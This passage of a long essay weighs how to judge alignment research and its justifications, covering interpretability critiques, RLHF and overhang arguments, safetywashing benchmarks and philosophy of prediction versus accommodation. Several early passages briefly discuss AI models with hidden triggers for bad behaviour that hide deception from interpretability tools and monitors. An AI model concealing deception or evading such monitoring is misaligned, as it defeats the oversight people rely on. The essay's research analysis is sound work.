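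He kept his main objection, that he couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than more conventional methods at a practical goal on a realistic task, although he found one company's claim to have done so interesting. He also listed serious problems with sparse autoencoders. A model rebuilt from their output would perform very poorly. And if a model had a hidden trigger for bad behavior, researchers who trained autoencoders on it using only data without the trigger would find no sign of the deception.

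Google DeepMind's interpretability team later expressed disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Within a few years, informed people had considered the technique a failure, then a surprising success, and then a partial disappointment. This supports Ngo's view that people judge novel research badly early on. It should also make defenders cautious about claiming that a late success settles the matter.

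### What one plausible future can refute

Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, thinks Segerie's essay is largely good and well argued, but he rejects what he calls blanket criticism, the claim that interpretability won't make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of possible futures. He says he can refute such a sweeping claim by describing just one future with a realistic chance of happening in which interpretability helps.

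One blanket objection is that a capable AI system could hide its deception so well that no tool would find it. Vaintrob accepts that such systems are possible in principle, but researchers only have to deal with the ones that training produces. Similarly, programmers prove some important programs correct even though no method can do this for every possible program.

Another objection is that a full explanation of a network would be hopelessly complicated. Vaintrob agrees that explaining everything down to the single neuron is neither likely nor desirable, but he thinks it may be unnecessary. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking the atoms in its steel. If deception is also a large-scale process that mostly doesn't depend on small details, a monitor might only need to check a handful of processes for each word the model writes.

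He is most sympathetic to the objection that dangerous AI will arrive before the tools are ready. But he thinks interpretability is further along than its skeptics believe. He compares it to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers were finding many new ways to probe atoms without being sure which of their discoveries were fundamental.

Vaintrob doesn't consider any of these stories more than 50% likely. He concludes only that *some* fundamental interpretability research is needed, and his method couldn't support much more than that, since Ngo's warning about convenient scenarios applies to it too. One plausible future is enough to refute the claim that interpretability can never help, but a funder couldn't use it to decide whether interpretability should get 5% of alignment research funding or half, and Segerie complained a good deal about proportions.

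### How much a long list of routes is worth

In the later review of his longlist, Nanda said he largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's responses to Segerie. Some made-up numbers illustrate why he would want several theories of impact instead of one fragile chain. A chain of five steps, each with a 70% chance of holding, has only about a 17% chance of holding as a whole. With 20 independent routes at 5% each, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. But the routes on his list would tend to fail together, so their value depends on what they have in common.

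Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher who commented on Segerie's essay, thought that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. Researchers would have to be able to explain nearly everything that almost any randomly chosen part of a model contributes. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), he estimated that the full explanation would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He considered the field very far from this, though he saw a clearer path for coarser methods that start from a model's large-scale features. If Greenblatt is right, the premise that most of Nanda's routes share is very demanding.

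Suppose this premise has a 30% chance of being true and no route can work without it. To keep each route's overall chance at 5%, each must have a one-in-six chance of working when the premise is true. If the premise is true, the chance that at least one of the 20 routes works is about 97%. But because the premise has only a 30% chance of being true, the overall chance is about 29%.

| Number of routes | Chance that at least one works if all are independent | Chance that at least one works if all need the same premise |
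|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |

If the routes share a premise, going from ten routes to 20 adds only four percentage points, while raising the chance of the premise from 30% to 40% would add about ten. A team in this position should therefore improve the basic tools rather than think up more uses for them. This is a good argument for Shah's approach, since pushing the boundaries of what interpretability can do is work on the premise. A funder should watch the premise closely, because if it fails, all 20 routes fail.

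The same arithmetic applies to the harms that Segerie found missing from the list. If a project could backfire in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. The size of each possible harm and benefit then matters. Neither count includes unforeseen effects, good or bad.

### Simple methods first

Ngo's 2026 post drew a reply from the lead of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, whom Ngo addresses as Sam. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check. Ngo had criticized researchers for working on simple methods, especially RLHF, that they saw as a step towards something better. Sam answered that ordinary science works this way.

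Suppose researchers train a model by debate, with people judging the arguments, and the model becomes more truthful. The debate may have caused the improvement, or the model may simply have learned from the judges' ratings, which RLHF would have supplied without any debate. Researchers can only tell which if they have already studied RLHF. A simple method may thus prove useful years later as a baseline for evaluating a better one, even if nobody ever relies on it for safety.

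Sam is much less willing than Ngo to trust curiosity alone, and thinks Ngo overrates people's ability to recognize real progress by argument. Practical applications help expose illusory insights. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer, but some versions produce equally convincing pictures when the network's trained numbers are replaced with random ones. Ngo replied that researchers learn very little from whether a method works compared with everything they could learn by studying it, and that a field often takes decades to recognize a breakthrough. That may be true, but a field will also ignore worthless ideas for decades, and its researchers need some way to tell which kind they have.

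Sam's other complaint was that Ngo had never weighed the good that alignment research did. Sam follows much the same policy as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, two alignment researchers whose choices Ngo criticizes, and accepts that anyone following a policy that made things worse should stop. Sam also accepts many of Ngo's examples of alignment work that made AI more profitable and so sped up investment. But Ngo seemed to take it for granted that the benefits were close to zero, and Sam pointed out several ways in which things could be worse:

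- AI systems could be causing far more havoc with the abilities they already have.
- They might not write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can easily monitor.
- They could be nearly useless for work that no program can score automatically, which includes much of the work of making AI safe.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to do the full calculation because he doubts anyone can do it reliably. But without it, he can't show that the harm outweighed the good, so Sam has no reason yet to accept that the policy failed.

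Sam conceded that such calculations tend to err in one direction. The effects of what a researcher did are easier to see than the effects of holding back, so assessments made in hindsight favor those who acted. Stories about research that eventually proved useful have the same bias, since they leave out what the same scientists might have discovered by working on something else.

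## Whether it matters when a justification was thought of

How much it matters when a justification was thought of depends mostly on what a funder can check. Suppose the team with the poor lie detector tells a funder that its project has brought students into the field, and a critic discovers that nobody on the team had thought of this until the detector failed. The team can reply that the discovery changes nothing because it doesn't affect whether the students came, while the critic can argue that it is a good reason to trust the claim less.

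### Judging a claim by where it came from

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of how somebody came to believe it. The usual example is August Kekulé, the chemist who dreamed of the structure of benzene. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, the dream is not evidence for or against his idea, which chemists had to test by other means. Similarly, a critic might show that a team building a lie detector thought of helping government inspectors only in the last week of the project, but that wouldn't show that the detector won't help them.

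But people often have to judge claims they can't test. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. A spectator who can't analyze the position can still trust the computer's move because she knows how the program searches for moves. She is right to judge the move entirely by its origin.

Yudkowsky agrees that the genetic fallacy is formally a fallacy, because the original cause of a belief is different from all the evidence now known for and against it. Once the evidence is clear enough, as it is for benzene, the origin stops mattering. Until then, he thinks people should give more credit to experts in fields that have earned respect, and should distrust people with suspect motives who offer no argument beyond their own authority. The philosopher Kevin Klement also defends some reasoning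 of this kind in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, which describes arguments that a belief is probably true given the best explanation of why it exists. A team's belief that it influences policy is good evidence if the best explanation for the belief is that officials keep phoning the team, but poor evidence if the best explanation is that the team's grant is about to end.

Yudkowsky's rule of thumb in *The Genetic Fallacy* is also that technical arguments, where they exist, get priority over speculation about people's personalities and motives. Critics of alignment research have not always followed this rule. Habryka and Shah, for example, argued mostly about how much of DeepMind's safety work aimed at legitimacy. Under the rule, they should have started with whether the experiments were useful.

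A funder can't test many indirect impact claims the way a chemist can test a hypothesis. Nobody can rerun the past five years without one conference paper to see whether machine learning researchers would have taken deception less seriously. The funder has to trust that the team looked fairly at the evidence, including the students who would have joined anyway and the colleagues the paper put off.

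### A conclusion written first

Alignment researchers know this problem best from a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). An auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. There are some unreliable signs of which box it is in, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with only the signs that favor box B. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes before estimating an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B.

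The two sheets may look much the same, but the inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, while the arguer would have written the same conclusion. A reader can therefore learn from the arguer's conclusion only which owner paid more. Better arguments above it can't make it a more reliable guide to the boxes, because the arguer would have written it anyway.

The real problem is that nothing about the boxes could have changed the arguer's mind, and the order of writing is only a sign of this. The essay *Against the Bottom Line* therefore focuses on how good the method behind a conclusion was, and whether people who use that method tend to do well. This partly supports those who defend late justifications. A researcher with an excellent record might choose projects by instinct and explain them afterwards. Even if her explanations may be worth little, her choices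 are worth something because, like Deep Blue's moves, they come from a method that has worked well. A funder who backs Ngo's ideal scientist, fascinated by birds and beetles, is relying on the same reasoning. It doesn't support a team that always continues whatever it already has the code for, however well the team writes.

Few researchers are as bad as the clever arguer. One commenter under *The Bottom Line* describes a milder case, in which someone tentatively answers 65 when an unbiased person would say 45, then looks at the evidence and settles on 55. The final answer is still wrong, but less so than the first, and a reader who knows roughly how large the bias is can correct for it.

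A reader can also assess the arguer's reasons directly. If the arguer mentions a blue stamp and the reader can see it, the stamp is still evidence, though the reader should also inspect box A. Yudkowsky says he meant the parable as a warning about one's own thinking, and he cautions against using it to dismiss conclusions one dislikes.

Another commenter asked how a reader could find out whether an author had started with the conclusion. The replies suggested checking the author's past accuracy, looking for incentives for bias, and testing a sample of the evidence for omissions. One reader observed that even a clever arguer can't sabotage a machine-verifiable proof, but that scientific claims are harder to check because onlookers must also be able to verify the experiments. A claim that a project raised the status of alignment is even harder to verify.

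### Choosing the best of twenty

A team can also end up with an inflated justification without wanting to deceive itself, because it considered many. Suppose a team thinks of 20 routes by which its project might do good, and all 20 are in fact worthless. The team estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its estimates are correct on average. But the best-looking of the 20 routes will appear to be worth about 1.87 on average, because the team has picked out its largest error. The best of five would appear to be worth about 1.16, and the best of 100 about 2.51.

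Cohen and Jensen, in *Overfitting Explained*, describe the same mistake in programs that build models from data. Such a program tries several components, picks the best, and then tests it as if it had been the only one tried. The chosen component looks better than it is, so the program adds components it should leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example involving human researchers, who compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance.

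How much a team overrates its chosen route to impact depends on how many candidates it considered, not on when it considered them. A team that chooses the most attractive of 20 routes before starting work will overrate it just as much as a team that does this at the end. In practice, a late search is more worrying because the team has had longer to think of candidates and seldom reports how many it rejected. Nanda's longlist is unusual in showing all 19 candidates.

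One remedy is to have someone who took no part in the search judge the winning route. If this person's errors are independent of the team's, the route's expected rating falls back to zero. A colleague who learned about the subject from the same enthusiastic talks would be a poor choice, because they will probably make some of the same errors.

### Facts that a theory predicts and facts it is built to fit

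Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about a closely related question, whether a fact supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when a scientist built the theory to fit it. In this debate, a theory *accommodates* a fact if a scientist designed it to fit that fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without such design. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". Karl Popper later made risky predictions the mark of a scientific theory.

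Most philosophers in the debate no longer think timing itself matters. Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that many people say Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted an oddity in Mercury's orbit, although astronomers had known about the oddity long before. They count it as a prediction because Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory. Likewise, a team that thinks of a route to impact through policy in its third year may have worked it out from how regulators behave, without using its own results. If the team chose the route because its detector had failed and one committee had enjoyed the demonstration, it fitted the route to those results.

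The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment to show why timing could matter. An onlooker watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next flip. A forecaster writes down all 100 results before the first flip, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the forecaster more about the last flip. Both people endorse the same sequence on the same evidence of 99 flips, but the forecaster's success suggests that he has a reliable method.

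The history of a claim matters less when the evidence is easy to interpret. Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the first 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can see that pattern, so it makes little difference who predicted the flips and who only watched them.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that prediction is valuable because of the danger of overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits their chance features. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it does not guard against this danger. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, repeat Hitchcock and Sober's example of Marsha, who measures her desk at 150 centimeters and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide. Marsha did nothing wrong by forming her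 belief to fit the measurement.

Late indirect impact claims can be reports of past results or forecasts. If the lie-detector team reports that nine students entered the field through its project, it has counted and recorded a result, much as Marsha did. But if the team says that its next project will bring in nine more, it is like the onlooker forecasting the hundredth flip. The first nine may have joined because the subject was fashionable that year, or because one student brought four friends. A theory of recruitment based on such accidents will fail the next time, so a funder has more reason to discount the forecast than the count.

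An accurate count can also fail to support the larger claim that the team wants to make. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, and he distinguishes a theory's core from the details it leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can shine the lamp through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Worrall's view, the pattern supports that wavelength only if there is separate reason to believe that light is a wave, and the pattern alone typically gives no such reason.

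A research agenda can similarly claim that its work will make AI safer without saying how. If the team sees that the work has attracted students and then names field-building as the route, it has used the students to fill in the missing detail. The students aren't also evidence that the agenda makes AI safer, especially if the team would have named a different route had something else happened. To support that claim, the team would need evidence about what the students went on to do.

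Peter Lipton's explanation is closer to what the critics of indirect claims suspect. He thought that scientists who need to fit an awkward fact tend to fudge. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Other chemists could reject this because it made no sense, without asking when anyone had thought of it. But people often can't see how forced their own explanations are, so an outsider can reasonably be wary of an explanation that somebody built to fit the facts. Douglas and Magnus add that statisticians have formulas for detecting when a curve fits its data too closely, but that no such formula exists for explanations. A theory of impact is an explanation in words, so a funder who can't find a forced step in it still has some reason to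 ask about its history.

This modest conclusion is widely accepted. Most defenders of prediction now say only that it is a symptom of something good, such as a reliable method or an unforced explanation. The economist John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that any extra confidence in the theory should rest on that reason. A lucky guess is no more credible for having been made early. If he is right, a team that named field-building in its proposal deserves extra trust only to the extent that it had grounds for the claim, such as an earlier project that attracted students. Copying all 19 of Nanda's arguments into a proposal would not justify any extra trust.

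Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who already has a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate or invent data that support it. If the scientist built the hypothesis around existing data, nobody can have faked the data to suit it. In the lie-detector case, a team that promised to recruit students has a motive to count generously, for example by treating anyone who came to two meetings as a recruit. An attendance list made before anybody thought of field-building is free of that particular motive. This supports some late justifications, but only if the list predates the justification. A team that draws up the list after choosing its new purpose has the same motive to count generously, and perhaps a stronger one if it has nothing else to report.

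The debate also shows what is wrong with presenting a late reason as an original one, even when the reason is true. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, changes her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the result she has already seen. She claims more support for her theory than she has, because her audience will treat the result as a successful forecast. A team does the same thing if it notices only later that its project trained researchers, but writes that this had always been its purpose. If it admits the reason came later, the funder can still count the students trained, but won't also credit the team with having foreseen them.

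### How large the discount should be

A convincing story told afterwards is weak evidence, because clever people can tell one about almost any project. If 20% of the projects a funder reviews have a real route to impact, and teams produce such a story for 95% of those projects and 90% of the rest, hearing one raises the chance that a project's route is real from 20% to only 21%.

Suppose instead that each team says in advance that at least five of its students will take jobs in AI safety within a year. This prediction has a 0.4 probability of coming true if the route is real and 0.1 if it isn't. It will come true for 80 teams in each group, so a success raises the chance that a team's route is real from 20% to 50%. A failure lowers it to about 14%. A team would need about 26 independent, convincing late stories to raise the funder's estimate as much as one success does.

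These figures are invented, but they show that the advance statement is stronger evidence because it was much more likely to come true if the route was real. Its timing doesn't otherwise affect the calculation. A team that promises beforehand to "strengthen the field" can claim success almost whatever happens, so its promise provides about as little evidence as the late story. A late claim can also be as well supported as the successful forecast. Suppose an outsider interviews the students and finds that most would otherwise have gone into unrelated work. If that finding is also four times as likely when the route is real, the funder should again move to 50%, even though the team thought of recruitment only after the detector failed.

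A funder should therefore discount a late justification and try to check it, but should not dismiss it. The 20-route example can show how the discount changes as checking gets easier. Suppose this time that the routes' true values vary around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The team again picks the route that looks best, and its error depends on how well anyone can check the claims.

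| Standard deviation of the error | Apparent value of the best-looking route | Its true value, on average | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 20% |

Even with the largest error, the chosen route is on average better than one picked at random, so rejecting it because of how the team found it would be a mistake. Believing the team's estimate would be a bigger mistake in that case, since it is more than three points too high. With the smallest error, the estimate is off by less than half a point, and the funder would lose far more by ignoring it than by believing it.

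Claims about recruitment can get close to the bottom row if the team kept a list of the students' names, because anyone can call them. It is much harder to check whether a paper made deception a respectable subject among machine learning researchers. A funder who first hears this claim in a final report should discount it heavily, unless someone asked those researchers about the subject before the paper appeared.

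## Benefits that nothing could refute and justifications that shift

A funder who can't call the students or survey the researchers can still examine the justification itself. Some patterns are more common when people defend a project they chose for other reasons. Six such patterns come up repeatedly in arguments about alignment research, though all six also occur in honest work.

### Benefits that no observation would count against

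Nobody can observe how the world would have gone without a project. If a researcher claims a benefit but never describes what would have happened otherwise, every outcome fits the claim, because the researcher can credit the project for a good outcome and say that a bad one would have been worse without it.

The overhang argument is the best-known example in alignment. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that developers could apply to AI. If the stock grows for years and developers then use it all at once, AI might leap from harmless to dangerous before anyone can study the systems in between. Faster progress now would use up the stock and make the later jump smaller. According to *What just happened?*, people had discussed overhangs since at least 2008, but only later began to use them as a reason to speed up AI.

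In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) uses the argument to defend his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He would much rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, since only those can show the kinds of deception they need to study. He therefore values an extra year early on less than an extra year later. He concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, but not that speeding it up is good.

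An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when developers use 64 times as much computing power as the whole chip supply provides today, and the supply doubles every year. Developers who use the whole supply from the start reach the danger point in six years. Developers who wait six years and then use all of it reach that point on the same date, but with no experience of the less powerful systems in between. In this example, starting early gives developers a lot of experience without bringing the danger closer.

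But developers who wait only four years jump to 16 times today's level and need two more years for the rest, as long as the early starters needed for it. Starting early then gives four more years with weak systems and no extra time with nearly dangerous ones. And if it sets off a boom in which the chip supply doubles every eight months, dangerous systems arrive after four years instead of six.

Ngo thinks that people who used the argument mostly skipped such questions. They picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed something else would hold progress back later. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", since the supposed bottleneck is always whatever safety advocates haven't yet found a reason to work on. Some advocates have even worked on getting US visas for AI researchers. Chip production was the best remaining candidate for a bottleneck, but the success of AI has since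 drawn enormous sums into hardware. Even so, Ngo says nobody can refute the argument, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation".

He also points out that many people in AI safety now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. If that can happen, a limited chip supply won't slow progress in the final stage, and the earlier acceleration only made that stage arrive sooner.

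One defender replied that Ngo had misread the argument. The defender said it implied that developers would pass through each level of ability more slowly if they reached it while there were fewer chips, not that dangerous AI would arrive later, and that this would also apply to a software-only singularity. Another reader answered that the singularity now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, so the attempt to use up the overhang came at almost the worst time. Sam Marks, the Anthropic team lead who had defended much of Christiano's work, conceded that the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". Someone who used to believe the arguments said that recent events counted against them, because delaying the language model boom by four years would not have made later progress much faster.

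The former believer's change of mind suggests that "unfalsifiable" is too strong, since that reader held a version of the argument specific enough for evidence to count against it. The argument becomes impossible to refute when it leaves out how long others would have waited and how the chip supply would respond. Ngo worried that different people would defend different versions at different times, and asked for a written statement of the argument. The defender could suggest nothing much better than Christiano's posts.

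People's conduct can reveal more than their arguments. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would relieve a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind, but someone worried about a compute overhang has an obvious reason not to build chip factories.

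A hard-to-test claim of benefit is, on its own, a very weak sign of post hoc rationalization. Almost everyone who works to prevent a rare disaster makes such claims, including engineers who maintain flood barriers through a dry decade. The sign is more serious if the researcher can't name any finding, even one that would be hard to obtain, that would lower their estimate of the benefit.

### Benefits that almost any project could claim

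Almost any project could promise to "grow the field", since nearly all research trains somebody and nearly any paper might inform a regulator. The benefit may be real, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer one project over another, and it probably wasn't much of a reason for a team to choose its project either.

In the comments under *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how "good for alignment" came to be used so loosely. He distinguishes work on the hard parts of the alignment problem from work meant to lead to more of it, and from work one step further removed. In what he admits is a very stylized history, Christiano's early theoretical proposals tackled the problem itself, his RLHF research was supposed to lead to more such work, and Dario Amodei scaled up language models to help research like Christiano's. Each step may have been sound, but anyone can add another, until even wiring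 a data center counts as alignment research.

In the same comments, one of the researchers behind the paper *Safetywashing* gives some evidence of how common the problem is, reporting that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. A developer could do better on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, so a team that cites such a score as its contribution to safety is making a claim that an ordinary commercial project could also make. The researchers recommend reporting each benchmark's correlation with capabilities instead of arguing in words about whether it is relevant to safety.

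When researchers claim a benefit that many projects share, they are often just being thorough, like a hospital that mentions it trains nurses. The claim is much more useful if it includes a number. If one project trains nine researchers for $200,000 and another trains two for the same money, a funder can compare them, even though both "grow the field".

### Moving between direct and indirect benefits

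A critic might tell the lie-detector team that its detector will fail on a model that has learned to hide its deception. The team could answer that the project's main value is the students it attracts. If the critic then asks whether a summer course would attract more students for less money, the team could reply that a course can't catch a deceptive model. Both answers are reasonable, but by switching between them the team avoids defending either benefit.

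The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a similar habit "motte and bailey", after a castle with a pleasant courtyard and a tower for defense. People make a bold claim, retreat to a more defensible one when challenged, and return to the bold one when the challenge passes. Critics do this too, and one reader thought Ngo's own post had something of this effect. Its narrow claim was that researchers had deceived themselves about what they were doing, but Ngo's separate belief that most current safety work won't help in the long run kept appearing in the post.

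Another reader defended people who move between justifications for speeding AI up. The reader argued that advancing alignment, preventing an overhang and gaining time for later research are closely connected, so honest people who explain one will often drift into another, and critics may mistake this for bad faith. This is a good defense, and it makes shifting justifications close to worthless as a sign of bad faith in a live conversation, where people rarely finish one point before starting the next.

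A shift in justification means more in writing, where a team has time to say how much each benefit counts. Suppose the lie-detector team attributes 60% of the project's value to catching deception, 25% to recruitment and 15% to policy. If a critic persuades the team that the detector is half as useful as they thought, the total should fall to 70% of what it was. The team can still mention recruitment, but it can't raise its estimate of recruitment's value to make up the difference unless it has learned something new about recruitment. If the total never falls, however many objections the team accepts, its conclusion doesn't depend on the listed benefits.

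### A new benefit just after the old one failed

Several readers of Ngo's post discussed a change in what safety-minded people at AI companies say they are doing. One reader said these people first promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but as their work came to advance capabilities more, they talked increasingly about the value of having people who care about the risks in positions of power. The reader called the shift "an amber flag" and found it more suspicious than a charity's move from farm animals to biosecurity, because the new plan amounted to empowering the people who proposed it.

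Another reader doubted that the aim was new. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment organizations, had long talked about responsible people using advanced AI for a decisive intervention. The reader guessed that Anthropic's founders had also argued early on that safety-minded people needed to be involved. If so, people began to emphasize an old benefit more, rather than inventing a new one. Both readers agreed that what people said at the time matters.

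A justification that shifts after a failure may have an innocent explanation, since a failure is a natural time to look for other uses. Pfizer tested the drug sildenafil as a treatment for angina, with disappointing results, but men in the trials reported erections. Pfizer then ran new trials for that purpose, which the drug could have failed, and eventually sold it as Viagra. The new trials gave even an observer who found the discovery suspiciously convenient a way to check the claim.

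Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists can always save a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption, and that they should accept only additions that make the theory more testable. An addition that merely removes the bad result is an *ad hoc* rescue. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Insisting that this planet existed but could not be detected would have been an ad hoc rescue.

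Imre Lakatos, a philosopher influenced by Popper, thought it was too harsh to judge a theory by one failure. In a 1970 essay he proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories with a shared core that scientists protect by adjusting the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that others have already found. Lakatos accepted that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as the scientist didn't hide its poor record.

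These criteria apply only partly to a theory of impact, which is a plan and not a description of nature. A good plan can fail. A project with a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe will probably achieve nothing, but that wouldn't show that the team was wrong to try. People should also change their plans when circumstances change. A general who finds the bridge destroyed and crosses at a ford isn't making an ad hoc rescue. Some plans succeed because people believe in them, as when funders pay for scholarships in a subject because they hear that it attracts students.

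Popper's criterion still applies to the factual claims within a plan, such as the claim that students who join a project will stay in the field. Lakatos's is more useful for the plan as a whole, because it concerns how the plan has changed. In a plan, the equivalent of a new prediction is a new action, along with a result that the team now expects but didn't before. If the lie-detector team really has come to see its project as training, it should spend less time raising the detector's accuracy by half a percent and more time supervising beginners, and it should be able to estimate how many of them will stay in the field. A team that changes its reason three times without changing its daily work looks much like a degenerating programme.

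A single change of justification is weak evidence of post hoc rationalization, since honest people also change their reasons after a failure. The evidence is considerably stronger when the justification changes repeatedly while the work and the team's expectations stay the same.

### Counting the good effects and excusing the bad ones

Most research that makes AI more useful has both good and bad effects, and someone else might have done it anyway. A researcher can exploit this by crediting the work with the good effects while treating the bad ones as inevitable. A commenter under Ngo's post called this "a kind of accounting fraud". Another replied that even a company with no interest in profit would have to keep up with the most advanced developers to have any influence on safety. This may be a good reason to accept the bad effects of keeping up, but they still need to be counted.

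RLHF is the most debated case. Christiano estimates that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, though he calls this a wild guess. One of his reasons is that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He also credits early RLHF with making research on harder alignment problems possible. But if others would have developed RLHF anyway, that research would also have become possible, only somewhat later.

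Habryka pressed a version of this objection in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He recalled people telling him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, so he didn't think they could now excuse its harms by saying it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had always thought someone else would probably do it. He then applied the same reasoning to the benefits of his work. The methods he had hoped to build on RLHF, such as debate, only began to work on models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He volunteered this as the most compelling argument against the value of his work, which suggests that he wasn't counting only the good effects.

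Critics can make the opposite mistake and blame one project for everything that followed. Habryka estimated the effect of ChatGPT at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano objected that if every important cause got as much credit, their effects would add up to far more than the total. He later noticed a flaw in this objection, which is that when independent causes make investment vary, their variances add up rather than the sizes of their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

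Christiano and Habryka then found that Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and the gap between them narrowed considerably. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed closer to eight to 16 weeks.

Asking how much sooner things happened because of a project makes it easier to treat its good and bad effects alike. If a team developed a method a year before anyone else would have, it should take credit for one year of the safety research the method allowed and accept blame for one year of its commercial effects.

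A team can have good reasons to judge a discovery's effects on profitability and on supervision differently. Thousands of engineers look for ways to make AI more profitable, and far fewer people work on supervising it, so the profitable part of a discovery may well be easier to replace. A team that relies on this argument should say who else would have produced each part. Without that explanation, the uneven treatment is a more serious sign of post hoc rationalization than a vague or untestable benefit, because the team has applied two different standards in the same argument.

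### One project that is best for everything

In *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines a man, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this suspicious convergence, because what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, and Oliver's love of opera is a more likely explanation for his claim.

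This holds even when the two purposes are related. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one skill at the expense of the other, and one of the many people who run nearly as fast probably throws better.

The same reasoning applies to 20 alignment projects rated for technical value and for recruitment. If both ratings are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the technically best project will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in technical value but only about 0.93 in recruitment, roughly where the fourth-best recruiter would be. Its team can fairly say that it recruits well, but would need separate evidence to say that it recruits best. If the two ratings were unrelated, the chance that the same project came top in both would be one in 20.

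Ngo's description of Anthropic's employees fits the pattern. He says they sometimes justify their work as a way to promote alignment, and at other times as a way to beat OpenAI or China. It would be surprising if one strategy were the best for all of these aims. But different employees may have different reasons, and a company with the most capable models might gain influence over several things at once. Lewis accepts that convergence is less surprising when the aims are closely correlated, when there are few options, or when a few options are far better than the rest. He also finds it unremarkable to claim only that the best option for one aim is pretty good for another.

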